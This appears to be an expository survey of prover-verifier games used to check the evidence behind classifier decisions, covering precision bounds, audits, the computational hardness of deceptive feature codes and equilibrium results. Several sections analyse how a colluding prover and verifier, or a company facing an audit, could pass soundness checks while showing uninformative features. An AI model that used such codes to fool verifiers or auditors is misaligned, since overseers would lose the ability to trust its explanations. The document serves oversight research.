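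But equal computing power doesn't guarantee equal success, because the same feature can be easy to find in one class and hard to find in the other. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a dataset where this happens. Each image in the first class has exactly k nonzero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed number s. Each also has a partner in the second class that contains the same k pixels among many other nonzero ones. The cooperative prover shows all the nonzero pixels for the first class, which requires no search, and any k + 1 nonzero pixels for the second. The verifier picks the first class when shown k pixels that add up to s, picks the second when shown k + 1 nonzero pixels, and otherwise abstains.

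The verifier classifies every image correctly, but the features for the first class have a precision of only 1/2, since each also occurs in the partner image. To exploit this, the adversary must find k pixels that add up to s in a crowded image. This is a form of the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. If the adversary can't find the pixels, soundness looks excellent, while α is close to zero. The features aren't bunched in either class, so κ doesn't reveal the problem. The example needs pixel values with many digits, because with ordinary 8-bit pixels a standard algorithm would find the right pixels quickly. Wäldchen and colleagues expect the surrounding features to matter much less in most real data.

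In less contrived cases, α can be low if the adversary simply searches at random. If an image has a million possible features and only one would fool the verifier, an adversary that tries 1,000 of them finds it in about one in 1,000 images. If the cooperative prover always succeeds, α is then about 0.001.

### The main bound

Let B be the class imbalance, meaning the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller one. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

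average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

The bound doesn't require any of the three players to be optimal, and features may depend on one another in any way. The proof has three steps, illustrated here with ε_c = 0.05, ε_s = 0.01, κ = 10 and α = B = 1.

1. **Collect the features that work.** For each class l, let F_l be the features with which the cooperative prover convinces the verifier, as in the definition of α.
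2. **Show that the set as a whole is informative.** By completeness, at least 95% of class-l inputs contain a feature from F_l. By soundness, at most 1% of inputs in the other class do, because a perfect adversary could fool the verifier on every one of them. With a weaker adversary, the ratio of the second share to the first is at most ε_s/(α(1 − ε_c)). Here the odds that an input with some feature from F_l belongs to the wrong class are at most 1 to 95, so the set has a precision of about 0.99.
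3. **Move from the set to single features.** By the definition of κ, the average odds for single features are at most κ times the odds for the set, or 10 to 95. This corresponds to a probability of 10/105, or about 0.095. (Averaging the odds before converting them can only overstate the probability of the wrong class, so it's safe.) Finally, the proof allows for the 5% of inputs on which the cooperative prover fails, whose features might have a precision close to zero. Subtracting both amounts from 1 gives 0.855.

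The second step uses only completeness, soundness and the adversary's strength. The two scores only let us infer the precision of everything the verifier accepts, and Wäldchen describes the problem as getting from that to the precision of what the prover shows. In the fish and fruit dataset, for example, the fish as a set have a precision of 6/7, because six of the seven images with any fish belong to class A, but each fish alone has a precision of 1/2.

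For that dataset, the bound is

1 − 1/7 − (6/7) / (6/7 + 6/7) = 5/14,

or about 0.36, against a true average precision of 1/2. The difference is exactly ε_c. The proof assumes the worst about the two crowded images, but whatever the prover shows from them also has a precision of 1/2. With n fish and n fruits, the bound is 1/2 − 1/(n + 1), which approaches the true value as n grows. No better general formula in the same quantities could improve much on the bound in this case.

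The bound is looser on other data. In the chain of numbers that Wäldchen and colleagues use to argue against debate, a verifier that judges each number separately can reach ε_c = ε_s = 1/3, with κ = 2. The lower bound on average precision is then 1/6, while they give the true value as 1/2.

The table shows what the bound guarantees when the cooperative prover succeeds on 95% of inputs and the adversary on 1%, with two classes of equal size. The information figures come from the relation between average precision and entropy given earlier.

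| κ/α | Average precision at least | Average information at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.67 bits |
| 10 | 0.855 | 0.40 bits |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0 bits |

The last row gives no assurance, since features with no information would have an average precision of 0.5. The bound falls to 0.5 when κ/α is about 78. Because κ and α appear only as a ratio, an adversary with a tenth of the cooperative prover's success rate weakens the guarantee as much as a tenfold increase in κ. Better soundness compensates for either, since κ/α can be ten times as high for the same bound if the adversary succeeds on 0.1% of inputs instead of 1%.

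Unequal classes barely change the precision bound, but they can stop it from guaranteeing that the features contain any information. If 90% of inputs belong to one class, B is 9, and the second row falls only from 0.855 to 0.846. But uninformative features then have an average precision of 0.82, because guessing the larger class is usually right. The bound allows 0.62 bits of uncertainty about the class to remain after seeing the feature, which is more than the 0.47 bits there were before seeing it.

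Wäldchen and colleagues prove the theorem for two classes. *Neural Concept Verifier* applies it to more by comparing each class in turn with all the others combined. With 1,000 classes of equal size, each comparison has an imbalance of 999 to 1, so precision would have to be above 0.999 before the formula guaranteed any information. *Neural Concept Verifier* uses the theorem to motivate its design and doesn't calculate the bound for its experiments. Its class-by-class results also provide no direct guarantee about the verifier's final choice among all the classes.

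### What can be measured and what has to be assumed

Anyone with a labeled test set can measure ε_c, ε_s and B. This is the main advantage over computing precision directly, which in rich data requires a trustworthy model of the whole distribution. But κ and α are unknown. Measuring α would require finding the inputs in the other class that contain one of the cooperative prover's features. In a collection of photographs, an exact patch almost never recurs, so there would be nothing to count. Finding κ would require searching over all possible sets of features.

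For simple data, κ and α can be bounded instead of assumed. If a table has 14 columns and the prover shows one of them, κ is at most 14, and an exhaustive adversary makes α at least 1. With ε_c = 0.05, ε_s = 0.001 and equal classes, average precision is then at least 0.935. But the bound is least needed for such data, where it is easiest to check, because most values recur so often that one could count how many of the people who share a value belong to each class.

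Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ and α are "O(1)", meaning that they stay within constant limits as the problem grows. This is a weak condition for a numerical guarantee, because a constant of 100 satisfies it as well as a constant of 1, and the table shows how much the bound depends on the size of these constants. They give two reasons to expect that κ will not be a problem. First, a code built on bunched features must be learned from training data and still work on test data, which rules out intricate sets of pixels that fit only the training examples. Second, they conjecture that such codes are computationally hard to find, and Wäldchen's 2023 paper supports this with hardness results. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the bound stayed below the measured precision.

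The theorem also assumes that each input has exactly one correct class. In the census data, a few people with identical records have different incomes, so no rule could classify them all correctly from the columns. This affects only 0.6% of the records. The problem would be larger in fields where experts often disagree about the label.

### Small samples and biased data

The ε_c and ε_s in the theorem are rates for the whole distribution, and a test set provides only estimates. Wäldchen and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average can stray from the true one. With N test inputs in each class, the true values of ε_c and ε_s exceed the measured ones by at most

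√(ln(4/η) / (2N)),

except with probability η. For N = 10,000 and η = 0.05, this allowance is about 0.015. That is small next to an ε_c of 0.05 but larger than an ε_s of 0.01, and the bound multiplies ε_s by κ. Adding the allowance to both rates lowers the guarantee for κ = 10 from 0.855 to 0.73, or from 0.40 bits to 0.15. To reduce the allowance to 0.001, one would need about 2.2 million test inputs in each class.

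The test distribution can also differ systematically from the true one. One way to account for this is to add a second allowance to both error rates, equal to the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of inputs within a class. Usually nobody knows how large this difference is.

The other way is more useful, because it concerns one feature at a time. Let d be the difference between a feature's precision in the dataset and its precision in the world. If its precision in the dataset is at least 1 − δ, its precision in the world is at least 1 − δ − d. When the main bound guarantees an average precision of 0.94, at least 70% of inputs have a shown feature with a dataset precision of 0.8 or more. (The paper's formula for this share multiplies by α where the main bound divides by it, apparently by mistake.) If one of these features has low precision in the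 world, d must be large, which means the dataset misrepresents that feature.

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with boats in PASCAL VOC, a collection of labeled photographs in which water is a strong sign of a boat. A prover trained on these pictures might show only water, and the verifier could still be complete and sound on the test set because few pictures without boats contain water. Anyone who looked at the features and recognized that water often has no boat on it could spot the bias, though the method wouldn't correct the classifier. An unreliable feature is harder to recognize when it is a scattered set of pixels.

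### An auditor with their own adversary

Wäldchen and colleagues propose using these guarantees to audit commercial classifiers, for example in hiring. A regulator would require the company to use a prover and a verifier with high completeness and soundness. The audit takes the classifier's own past decisions as the correct classes, because its purpose is to find out what those decisions depended on. Completeness is then perfect by definition, and with equal classes the bound simplifies to

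average precision ≥ 1 / (1 + κε_s/α).

The auditor tests soundness by running their own adversary on past applications. It searches for parts of rejected applications that make the verifier output "hire", and parts of successful ones that make it output "reject". If it rarely succeeds and κ is low, the features that the company's prover shows must be informative about the decisions. The auditor can then check whether those features include race, sex or anything closely correlated with either. The auditor needs to query the verifier with partial applications, but doesn't need a model of the applicant population.

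If the auditor measures ε_s = 0.01 on equal numbers of accepted and rejected applications, the guaranteed precision is 0.91 when κ/α = 10 and 0.5 when κ/α = 100. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on whether the auditor's adversary is as capable as the company's prover, as Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge. A company could spend far more on its prover than the auditor can on an adversary, and a good soundness score might then reflect only a weak search. For applications with a dozen or so columns, the auditor can avoid this problem by trying every combination. The auditor must still assume that κ is low, and a company that wanted to hide discrimination would have a reason to look for bunched features.

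Even a successful audit doesn't settle questions of cause. The adversary stops the prover from creating correlations through its choice of what to show, but not from using correlations already in the data. In the census records, for example, relationship status is a good predictor of sex. A prover that shows "husband" for men is giving real evidence, so the verifier can use it to discriminate by sex and still be sound. The auditor sees the column but still has to decide whether using it is acceptable. Wäldchen and colleagues leave that decision to society.

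A feature can have high precision without being part of what makes an object belong to its class. Water, for example, can be excellent evidence of a boat but has nothing to do with what makes an object a boat. Wäldchen and colleagues point to a 2020 paper, *Invariant Rationalization*, as progress toward selecting causal features. Its method compares data from several environments to find features that predict the class in the same way in all of them, since an accidental correlation is likely to change between environments.

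## How hard deceptive features are to find

The lower bound on precision depends on κ, which measures how unevenly features cluster in the two classes, and on α, the adversary's success rate relative to the cooperative prover's. Nobody can measure either in rich data, so trust in the bound depends partly on what computers can find in a reasonable time. A high κ may do little harm if uninformative codes are hard to find, but a bad verifier will look sound if a code is easy to use and hard to expose.

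### A code that is hard to expose

In the subset-sum dataset of Wäldchen and colleagues, the adversary has the hard task of finding k pixels that add up to s in a crowded image from the second class, while the cooperative prover doesn't have to search.

Suppose k is 3, s is 100, and the nonzero pixels of a crowded image have the values 12, 17, 23, 31, 38, 46 and 59. The only three that add up to 100 are 23, 31 and 46, and the adversary can find them by trying at most 35 sets of three. With 200 nonzero pixels and k = 100, there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ sets of 100 to try.

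If the adversary finds the hidden pixels in a share p of the crowded images, the measured ε_s is p. Every crowded image contains a feature that the cooperative prover uses for the first class, and the cooperative prover never fails, so α is also p. The ratio ε_s/α in the bound is therefore 1, however weak the adversary is. These features have κ = 1, so with classes of equal size the bound guarantees an average precision of 1/2. The actual average is 3/4, because the features for the first class have a precision of 1/2 and those for the second have a precision of 1.

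So the theorem holds, but an auditor who doesn't know α can't use it. An auditor who measured an ε_s of 0.001 and assumed α was 1 would calculate a guarantee of 0.999.

Each pixel value would need nearly 60 digits for the original 100 pixels to be the only 100 that add up to s. If the 200 values were between 1 and 255, about one in every 2,000 random sets of 100 pixels would add up to s.

### An adversary that guesses

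For an adversary that searches at random, α is easy to work out. Suppose an image contains K possible features, only one of them would fool the verifier, and the adversary tries n different ones. It finds the right one with probability n/K. If it may try the same feature twice, the probability is

1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ,

which is almost the same when n is much smaller than K. This probability equals α if the cooperative prover always succeeds. If the cooperative prover sometimes fails, or if several features would fool the verifier, α is higher. (Wäldchen and colleagues print the fraction upside down, as K/n, which would make α larger the less the adversary searched.)

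A 28 × 28 image has 576 positions for a 5 × 5 patch, so 100 random tries give an α of about 0.16, and the adversary could easily try all 576. If the prover may show any ten pixels, there are about 2 × 10²² choices, and a billion tries give an α of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The soundness error needed to make up for such a small α is too small to measure with any test set.

No such formula exists for the optimizers and neural networks that experimenters use as adversaries. *Neural Concept Verifier* gives both provers the same architecture and treats this as heuristic evidence that α is close to 1. Using the same architecture would not help with the subset-sum dataset, where only the adversary has to search.

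### A code that is hard to find

Wäldchen considers a prover and verifier that collude to score well on completeness and soundness while using features with low precision. The adversary is perfect in this model, so α isn't an issue. The pair's success depends on whether they can find a good code, assuming the dataset contains one.

The model is a graph with three groups of points: inputs in the class, inputs outside it, and features, which Wäldchen calls certificates. A line joins each feature to every input that contains it. The prover chooses one feature for each in-class input, and the verifier decides which features to accept as evidence of the class. Completeness and average precision, Pr(M), are measured only over in-class inputs. Soundness is the share of inputs outside the class that contain no accepted feature.

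In the *deceptive selection problem*, the colluding pair receives such a graph and two allowances, ε_c and ε_s. It must maximize 1 − Pr(M) while keeping completeness at least 1 − ε_c and soundness at least 1 − ε_s.

Wäldchen shows that any program for this problem would also solve densest-k-subgraph, a well-studied network problem. The task is to choose k points of a network with as many links among them as possible. For example, in a network of ten points, a to j, with links ab, bc, ca, cd and de, the best choice for k = 3 is a, b and c, which have three links among them.

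We can turn this network into a deceptive selection problem with one out-class input for each point and two in-class inputs for each link, which gives ten inputs in each class. Each link also has an honest feature and a deceptive one, both of which occur in the link's two in-class inputs. The honest feature occurs nowhere else, so its precision is 1. The deceptive feature also occurs in the out-class inputs for the two ends of the link, so its precision is 2/4. Because the classes are the same size, the deceptive feature carries no information about the class.

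The allowance ε_c is 1/11, or in general 1/(2|E| + 1), where |E| is the number of links. A single failure among the ten in-class inputs would exceed it, so the verifier has to accept every feature the prover uses. The allowance ε_s is k/10 = 0.3, so the adversary may succeed on at most three out-class inputs. Each time the pair switches a link to its deceptive feature, the adversary can fool the verifier on the inputs for both ends of that link.

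| Links using the deceptive feature | Out-class inputs that fool the verifier | Soundness | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 1 |
| cd, de | c, d, e | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| ab, bc, ca | a, b, c | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| All five | a, b, c, d, e | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row breaks the soundness limit. Within the limit, the pair does best by finding the three points with the most links among them, which is the original network problem.

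If l links use the deceptive feature, then 2l of the 2|E| in-class inputs have a feature with precision 1/2, and

1 − Pr(M) = (2l × ½) / (2|E|) = l / (2|E|).

The paper prints l/2 without dividing by the number of links, |E|, but this doesn't affect the argument because |E| is fixed for any given network. Finding the largest possible l is NP-hard, so no program can solve every case of deceptive selection in polynomial time unless P = NP.

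A colluding pair doesn't need the best possible code, so Wäldchen also considers approximate solutions. Because 1 − Pr(M) is proportional to l, a program that always comes within some factor of the worst deception also comes within that factor of the densest subgraph. Under a conjecture about random networks, no polynomial-time program can guarantee a factor better than about n^(1/4) for a network of n points. The number of features, m, is twice the number of links and so less than n². Therefore, no polynomial-time program can guarantee coming within a factor of m^(1/8−ε) of the worst deception, for any ε > 0. With 10¹⁶ features, m^(1/8) is 100, but the result is about growth rates and doesn't set an exact limit for a dataset of any particular size.

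### The conjecture behind the factor

*Minimizing the Union* (Chlamtáč, Dinitz and Makarychev, 2016) states the conjecture, called Dense versus Random, in terms of *log-density*. This is the exponent when the average number of links per point is written as a power of the number of points. A random network of 10,000 points with 100 links each has a log-density of 1/2, because 100 is the square root of 10,000. Another network might look similar but contain a group of 100 points that average just under ten links to one another, giving the group a log-density just under 1/2. In the random network, the points in a typical group of 100 would average about one link to one another.

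The conjecture is that no polynomial-time program can reliably tell two such networks apart as they grow, if the group has at most √n points and a lower log-density than the network around it. The best known algorithm for densest-k-subgraph guarantees an approximation factor of n^(1/4+ε), which can hardly be improved if the conjecture is true.

Much less has been proved from P ≠ NP alone. Laekhanukit, Manurangsi and Trabelsi (2026), in *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph*, note that nobody has shown that approximation within even a factor of 1.001 is NP-hard. There are results under stronger assumptions, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3SAT, a standard problem in logic, takes exponential time. *NP-Hardness and a PTAS for Maximum Interval Multicover* (2026) cites a proof that this hypothesis rules out approximation within "almost polynomial"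 factors, which grow more slowly than any fixed power of n. Wäldchen's reduction preserves the approximation factor, so this weaker result would also apply to deceptive selection.

### Codes designed to pass an audit

A company facing an audit could instead decide how uninformative its features should be, then look for the code that fools the verifier on the fewest out-class inputs. Suppose it wants an average precision of 0.7 in the ten-point network, which requires three links to use the deceptive feature. The links ab, bc and ca expose three out-class inputs, while any other three links expose at least four.

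Wäldchen derives a stronger factor for this version, m^(1/4−ε), from the problem of choosing k sets whose union is as small as possible. The exponent is larger because the known limit for that problem is already stated in terms of the number of sets, which corresponds to the number of features. But the result assumes a stronger conjecture, which extends Dense versus Random to hypergraphs, where an edge can join more than two points.

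The difficulty comes from having to find a target number of deceptive features. Chlamtáč and colleagues show that if the number of sets is left open, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the collection with the fewest elements per set. In this model, a company could therefore find the code that exposes the fewest out-class inputs per deceptive feature. That code might be too small to be useful or so large that it fails the audit, but a company with flexible aims could try it first.

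### Worst cases and ordinary data

Wäldchen warns that the hardness result doesn't yet rule out deception. One reason is that the two scores reveal the precision of the accepted features as a set, and the average precision of the features shown can be lower. In the worst case, the average's shortfall from 1 is larger than the set's by a factor of order m.

With 100 fish and 100 fruits, for example, m is 200. The shortfall is about 0.01 for the fish as a set and 0.5 for each fish alone, 50 times as large. Since 200^(1/8) is about 1.9, a limit of that size would still allow a colluding pair to reach a shortfall of 0.26. In fact, the pair can reach 0.5 without a difficult search, because "fish means class A" is an obvious rule to try.

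The theorem concerns the worst case. It rules out a program that succeeds on every graph, but it doesn't establish how hard the search is on a particular dataset. Wäldchen points out that training a classifier is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet people train classifiers successfully on real data. Finding honest evidence is hard in the worst case too. Wäldchen and colleagues cite a proof that, for neural networks with two or more layers, it is NP-hard even to approximate the smallest feature with high precision. Their answer is to train a prover anyway and check the result on a test set. If training can find good features despite worst-case hardness, it may also find deceptive ones.

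Deception would also do little damage in the networks behind the conjecture. A network of 10,000 points with 100 links each has 500,000 links, and any 100 of its points have at most 4,950 links among them. Even a perfect deceiver could therefore lower the average precision only to about 0.995. Wäldchen argues that a strong enough hardness result would keep the features far from uninformative, since the shortfall can't exceed 1. But that would require hard cases in which the worst code is seriously misleading, and these networks don't provide them.

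Wäldchen and colleagues' other argument, that a code must also work on test data, doesn't depend on computing time. This requirement excludes codes that are long lists of memorized features. In the red-pixel dataset, a verifier that had memorized 10,000 of the 184,756 patterns would recognize only about 5% of them, so its completeness on new images would be low, while a verifier that had learned the rule "ten red pixels" would recognize them all. The requirement therefore doesn't exclude codes with a simple rule, such as those based on the fish, the red pixels, or the sea and sky.

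Ordinary training rewards completeness and soundness but, unlike collusion, does not reward low precision. In Wäldchen's construction, the honest features already achieve perfect scores, so ordinary training would not push the prover and verifier toward deceptive ones. In the fish and fruit dataset, by contrast, a prover limited to one item has no informative feature to show, so it scores well by using the uninformative code.

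Wäldchen suggests strengthening the result by proving that deceptive selection is hard on average. Dense versus Random is a promising starting point because it already concerns random graphs, but the proof would have to average over the graphs that real inputs and features form, and someone would need to study their structure. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published proof of average-case hardness and no estimate of κ for a real image or text dataset. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2026) still treats κ and α as assumptions that "cannot in general be estimated from data".

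## Who commits first: game theory and small simulations

Wäldchen and colleagues' lower bound on precision doesn't require the players to be at equilibrium, so it applies to whatever players training produces, but it doesn't explain why training should produce good ones. Anil and colleagues looked for versions of the game in which the players' own incentives lead to reliable evidence, and found that whether they do depends on who commits to a strategy first.

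In their game, the verifier earns its reward by answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The single prover earns its reward from a "yes", true or not, so it is cooperative when the right answer is "yes" and adversarial when it is "no". If the verifier gives "yes" a probability of q, the losses are:

- **Prover:** −log q on every input
- **Verifier:** −log q if the right answer is "yes", and −log(1 − q) if it is "no"

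### Payoffs in a two-message game

In the paper's illustrative problem, the input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the question is whether it is 1. The prover can send the input itself or a blank, but never the wrong digit. The verifier sees only the message. The original version lets the verifier be certain, which makes some losses infinite. With its confidence capped at 99%, the average losses in bits are:

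| Prover sends | Verifier's rule | Prover's loss | Verifier's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input | "Yes" only to a 1 | 3.33 | 0.01 |
| The input | Even odds always | 1 | 1 |
| A blank | "Yes" only to a 1 | 6.64 | 3.33 |
| A blank | Even odds always | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the prover commits first. If it commits to sending the input, the verifier's best reply is to answer "yes" only to a 1, which gives the prover a loss of 3.33 bits. If it commits to sending blanks, the verifier can do no better than guess at even odds, which gives the prover a loss of 1 bit. So the prover sends blanks, which give the verifier no information about the input. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of overwhelming the public with disinformation.

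Blank messages give the prover a higher reward than truthful ones because the reward is the logarithm of the probability the verifier gives to "yes". Half the inputs are 1s, so a verifier that replies well gives "yes" an average probability of one half, whatever the prover has committed to. A confident rejection lowers the prover's reward far more than a confident acceptance raises it, so the reward is highest when the verifier is unsure about every input. If the reward were the number of acceptances, blanks and truthful messages would tie.

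When the verifier commits first, it can commit to answering "yes" only to a 1. The prover's best reply is then to send the input, because sending blanks would double the prover's loss. The verifier's loss is 0.01 bits instead of 1, so it chooses this rule.

If both players choose at the same time, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. The truthful prover and the verifier that trusts only a 1 form such an equilibrium, but so do the prover that sends blanks and the verifier that ignores messages. In the second pair, the prover can't gain by sending better evidence because the verifier would ignore it, and the verifier can't gain by trusting messages because they are all blank.

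### The general result

The timing of the input matters too. If the verifier sees the input before choosing its rule, it can in theory choose the constant rule that is right for that input, and the message becomes irrelevant. Anil and colleagues compare eight orderings of prover, verifier and input. Four fail for this reason, and one fails because the prover sends uninformative messages. When the prover and verifier play simultaneously before the input appears, every reliable protocol is an equilibrium, but so are some unreliable ones. In the remaining two orderings the verifier commits first, and the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols.

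The proof for verifier-first play assumes that a rule exists under which the right messages can always produce a correct "yes" and no message can produce a false one. A verifier that commits first can choose this rule and bring its loss to zero. Any rule that misses a true "yes", or that some message can fool, has a positive loss once the prover has replied, so the verifier won't choose it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proves a similar result for a game in which a "translator" stands between a problem solver and the verifier. At any verifier-first equilibrium of this game, the protocol is complete and sound, and the translator is faithful to the solver. This proof also assumes that a perfect classifier exists.

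Having the verifier commit first isn't right for every game. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has the prover commit first because its soundness proof builds the opposing player by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, which requires a fixed prover.

### What gradient descent does

Training may not reach a good equilibrium even when one exists. Anil and colleagues prove that training does reach one in a version of the two-message game with several interchangeable blanks, if both players learn by gradient descent and each treats the other's current strategy as fixed. Their proof also assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover.

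To see why it works, let a be the share of 1s for which the prover sends a 1, and suppose it sends a blank for everything else. The best reply to a blank is a "yes" probability of

q = (1 − a) / (2 − a).

This is 0.5 when a is 0, 0.33 when a is 0.5 and 0.09 when a is 0.9. Sending a 1 always gets a "yes", so the prover sends it more often. Blanks then become stronger evidence of a 0, which makes sending a 1 even more attractive.

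A prover that commits first takes this reaction into account. Each proof of a 1 makes its blanks on the 0s less believable. Once the verifier has adjusted, the prover's average loss rises from 1 bit at a = 0 to 1.19 at a = 0.5 and 1.90 at a = 0.9. Gradient descent on that loss pushes a back to 0, and the paper proves that the prover ends up sending only blanks. The good result depends on a prover that doesn't anticipate how the verifier will learn.

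### Two simulations and a frozen verifier

Anil and colleagues trained small neural networks on two tasks. They updated the prover and verifier in turn and looked for a Nash equilibrium, because directly finding an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first takes a lot of computation. This could have led to a bad equilibrium, and high training accuracy wouldn't have ruled one out, because the verifier might have been responding to a "tell", an accidental feature of the prover's messages that correlates with the answer.

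They therefore froze the verifier after training and attacked it in two ways. They either kept training the prover against it or replaced the prover with a strong optimizer that searched for the most persuasive message for each input. For comparison, they ran both attacks on verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover.

The first task was the two-message game with 16 possible messages. The second, FindThePlus, is closer to showing part of an image. Each 10 × 10 image contains one 3 × 3 plus sign, either blue or red, among random-looking pixels of both colors. The prover argues that the plus is blue. It sends a list of 32 numbers, which the verifier converts into positions for four magnified windows on the image. The verifier's classifier receives only the contents of these windows.

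| Task | Training | "Yes" inputs accepted | "No" inputs rejected, retrained prover | "No" inputs rejected, optimized messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-message game | Prover-verifier game | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two-message game | Cooperative | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| FindThePlus | Prover-verifier game | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| FindThePlus | Cooperative | 100% | 0% | 0% |

(The paper heads the last two columns "precision", but its captions refer to specificity, the share of "no" inputs that the verifier rejects. A verifier that accepted everything in a balanced dataset would have a precision of 50%, not zero.)

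In FindThePlus, the prover trained in the game learned to send the location of a blue plus if the image contained one, and the verifier accepted it. Otherwise, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it. In the cooperative pair, the prover could influence the verifier only by choosing where the windows went, yet after retraining it could get a "yes" for every image with a red plus. The verifier had learned to rely more on the location the prover chose than on what the image showed there.

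These results show that training can find a reliable protocol, but not how often it does. For FindThePlus, the table gives the best of four training runs, taken when the verifier best resisted optimized messages. The verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. The researchers also first trained the prover to classify the images, and found that too much of this training made the final result worse. They acknowledge that the verifier might accept false proofs that neither attack found.

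### When the best verifier makes mistakes

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) puts these games into one framework that specifies the provers and verifiers, their communication channels, who may speak in each round, and each player's loss. The verifier must be unable to solve the problem alone, any prover must be able to solve it, and their goals must differ. Anil and colleagues' game, debate, and the Merlin-Arthur game are all special cases. But in the formal version every player sees the whole input, even in the Merlin-Arthur game, so the framework addresses whether the verifier reaches the right answer, not whether a feature is informative by itself.

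Hammond and Adam-Day also allow for imperfect verifiers. Following complexity theory, they call a protocol valid if its worst-case completeness and soundness errors satisfy ε_c + ε_s < 1. This is a weak requirement, chosen for classical verifiers, which can reduce their errors by repeating the protocol.

When errors are allowed, equilibria and valid protocols no longer always match. In the paper's counterexample, inputs are numbers from 0 to 3, and the right answer is "yes" for odd numbers. The verifier picks one of two imperfect rules at random, with probabilities of 5/8 and 3/8. If the prover sends 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, the verifier accepts every odd number. No message gets an even number accepted more than 5/8 of the time, so the protocol is valid. But it isn't an equilibrium, because the prover can raise its chance of a "yes" on input 2 from 3/8 to 5/8 by sending 2 instead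 of 0.

The example is also meant to show that an equilibrium can be invalid, but this part doesn't work as printed, because the prover would gain by changing its message for the input 3. The true equilibrium is valid. An equilibrium can be invalid in a simpler case, though. Suppose 99% of right answers are "yes", and the verifier's only test accepts 60% of "yes" inputs and 30% of "no" inputs. Using the test is valid, since the error rates add up to 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. But a verifier that maximizes its accuracy will ignore the test and always answer "yes", which is right 99% of the time but lets anyone fool it on every "no" input.

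Hammond and Adam-Day respond by replacing average losses with worst-case ones. The verifier minimizes ε_c + ε_s, and the prover minimizes ε_c − ε_s. They prove that a protocol is valid exactly when it is an approximate verifier-first equilibrium of this game. The approximation can be loose, because they set the verifier's tolerance at 1 minus the lowest sum of errors it can guarantee. If that sum is 0.1, a verifier with a sum of 0.99 is still at an approximate equilibrium.

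Worst-case error is also hard to train on, because a sample may not contain the worst case. The paper gives two ways to address this. One is to assume that similar inputs produce similar losses, so that a large enough sample comes close to the worst case. The other is to add a player that searches for the inputs on which the verifier does worst. Reaching a verifier-first equilibrium is also difficult. The standard method requires a calculation that is impractical for large networks, and it has the prover learn much faster than the verifier, the reverse of what Anil and colleagues assumed in their proof.

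### Protocols with questions

In the new protocols, the verifier can ask questions. The table gives the class of problems that each protocol could solve if the provers had unlimited computing power and the verifier ran in polynomial time.

| Protocol | Provers | Rounds | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message, from Anil and colleagues | 1 | 2 | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur | 2 | 2 | MA |
| Debate | 2 | Many | PSPACE |
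| Neural interactive proof (nip) | 1 | Many | PSPACE |
| Multi-prover version (mnip) | 2 | Many | NEXP |

NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, and MA lets the checker use random numbers. PSPACE contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. NEXP is larger still, and a verifier can check answers to its problems by questioning two provers that can't talk to each other. Both new protocols also have "zero-knowledge" versions, which train the prover to reveal nothing except the answer. This helps protect private information, but it also means the prover doesn't explain the answer.

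Hammond and Adam-Day first tested the protocols on graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their points. Each network had 7 to 11 points. The verifier's neural network was too shallow to distinguish some pairs on its own. With nip it learned to classify matching pairs almost perfectly, while the other protocols brought no improvement. The task suits nip because the verifier can pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other, which isn't possible when the prover sends only a single message.

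The second test was to check Python programs against a written specification. The researchers took human solutions to 4,877 programming problems and had a language model insert a subtle bug into a copy of each, typically by changing about seven characters. The provers were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the verifiers copies of the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Over eight rounds, the researchers fine-tuned the provers and verifiers on the conversations in which those models had earned a reward.

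Every protocol did better than a verifier trained alone, and nip and mnip had the largest gains, about 11%. To approximate the worst case, the researchers ran each test problem ten times and counted the problems on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols also did better than the lone verifier on this measure, and mnip did best.

The lone verifier was a weak baseline, though. It rejected too many programs, and so did the verifier in debate, where one prover only has to point to a single bug while the other has to defend every line. Training made the bias toward rejection worse because it kept only the conversations that ended in a correct verdict. When the researchers replaced some of the verifier's verdicts with the right answers during training, the lone verifier became much more accurate. Every protocol also did better on the ten-run test, but average accuracy rose for some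 protocols and fell for others. The original gain of 11% was therefore probably due in part to the training method. In slides for a 2025 conference, Hammond and Adam-Day wrote that there was "still much progress to be made on training algorithms".

### Why a skeptical listener gets the facts

Economists had long studied speakers who can hide facts but can't invent them. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considers a seller who knows several facts about a product and wants the buyer to buy as much as possible. The seller can withhold any fact but can't make false statements, perhaps because the buyer can test the product.

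Suppose quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the seller can prove it or stay silent. If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would expect a quality of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would do better to prove it. The average among silent sellers would then be 2, so sellers with a 3 would prove theirs too. That would lower the average to 1.5, and sellers with a 2 would follow. In the end, only sellers with a 1 stay silent, so the buyer correctly assumes that any silent seller has the lowest quality.

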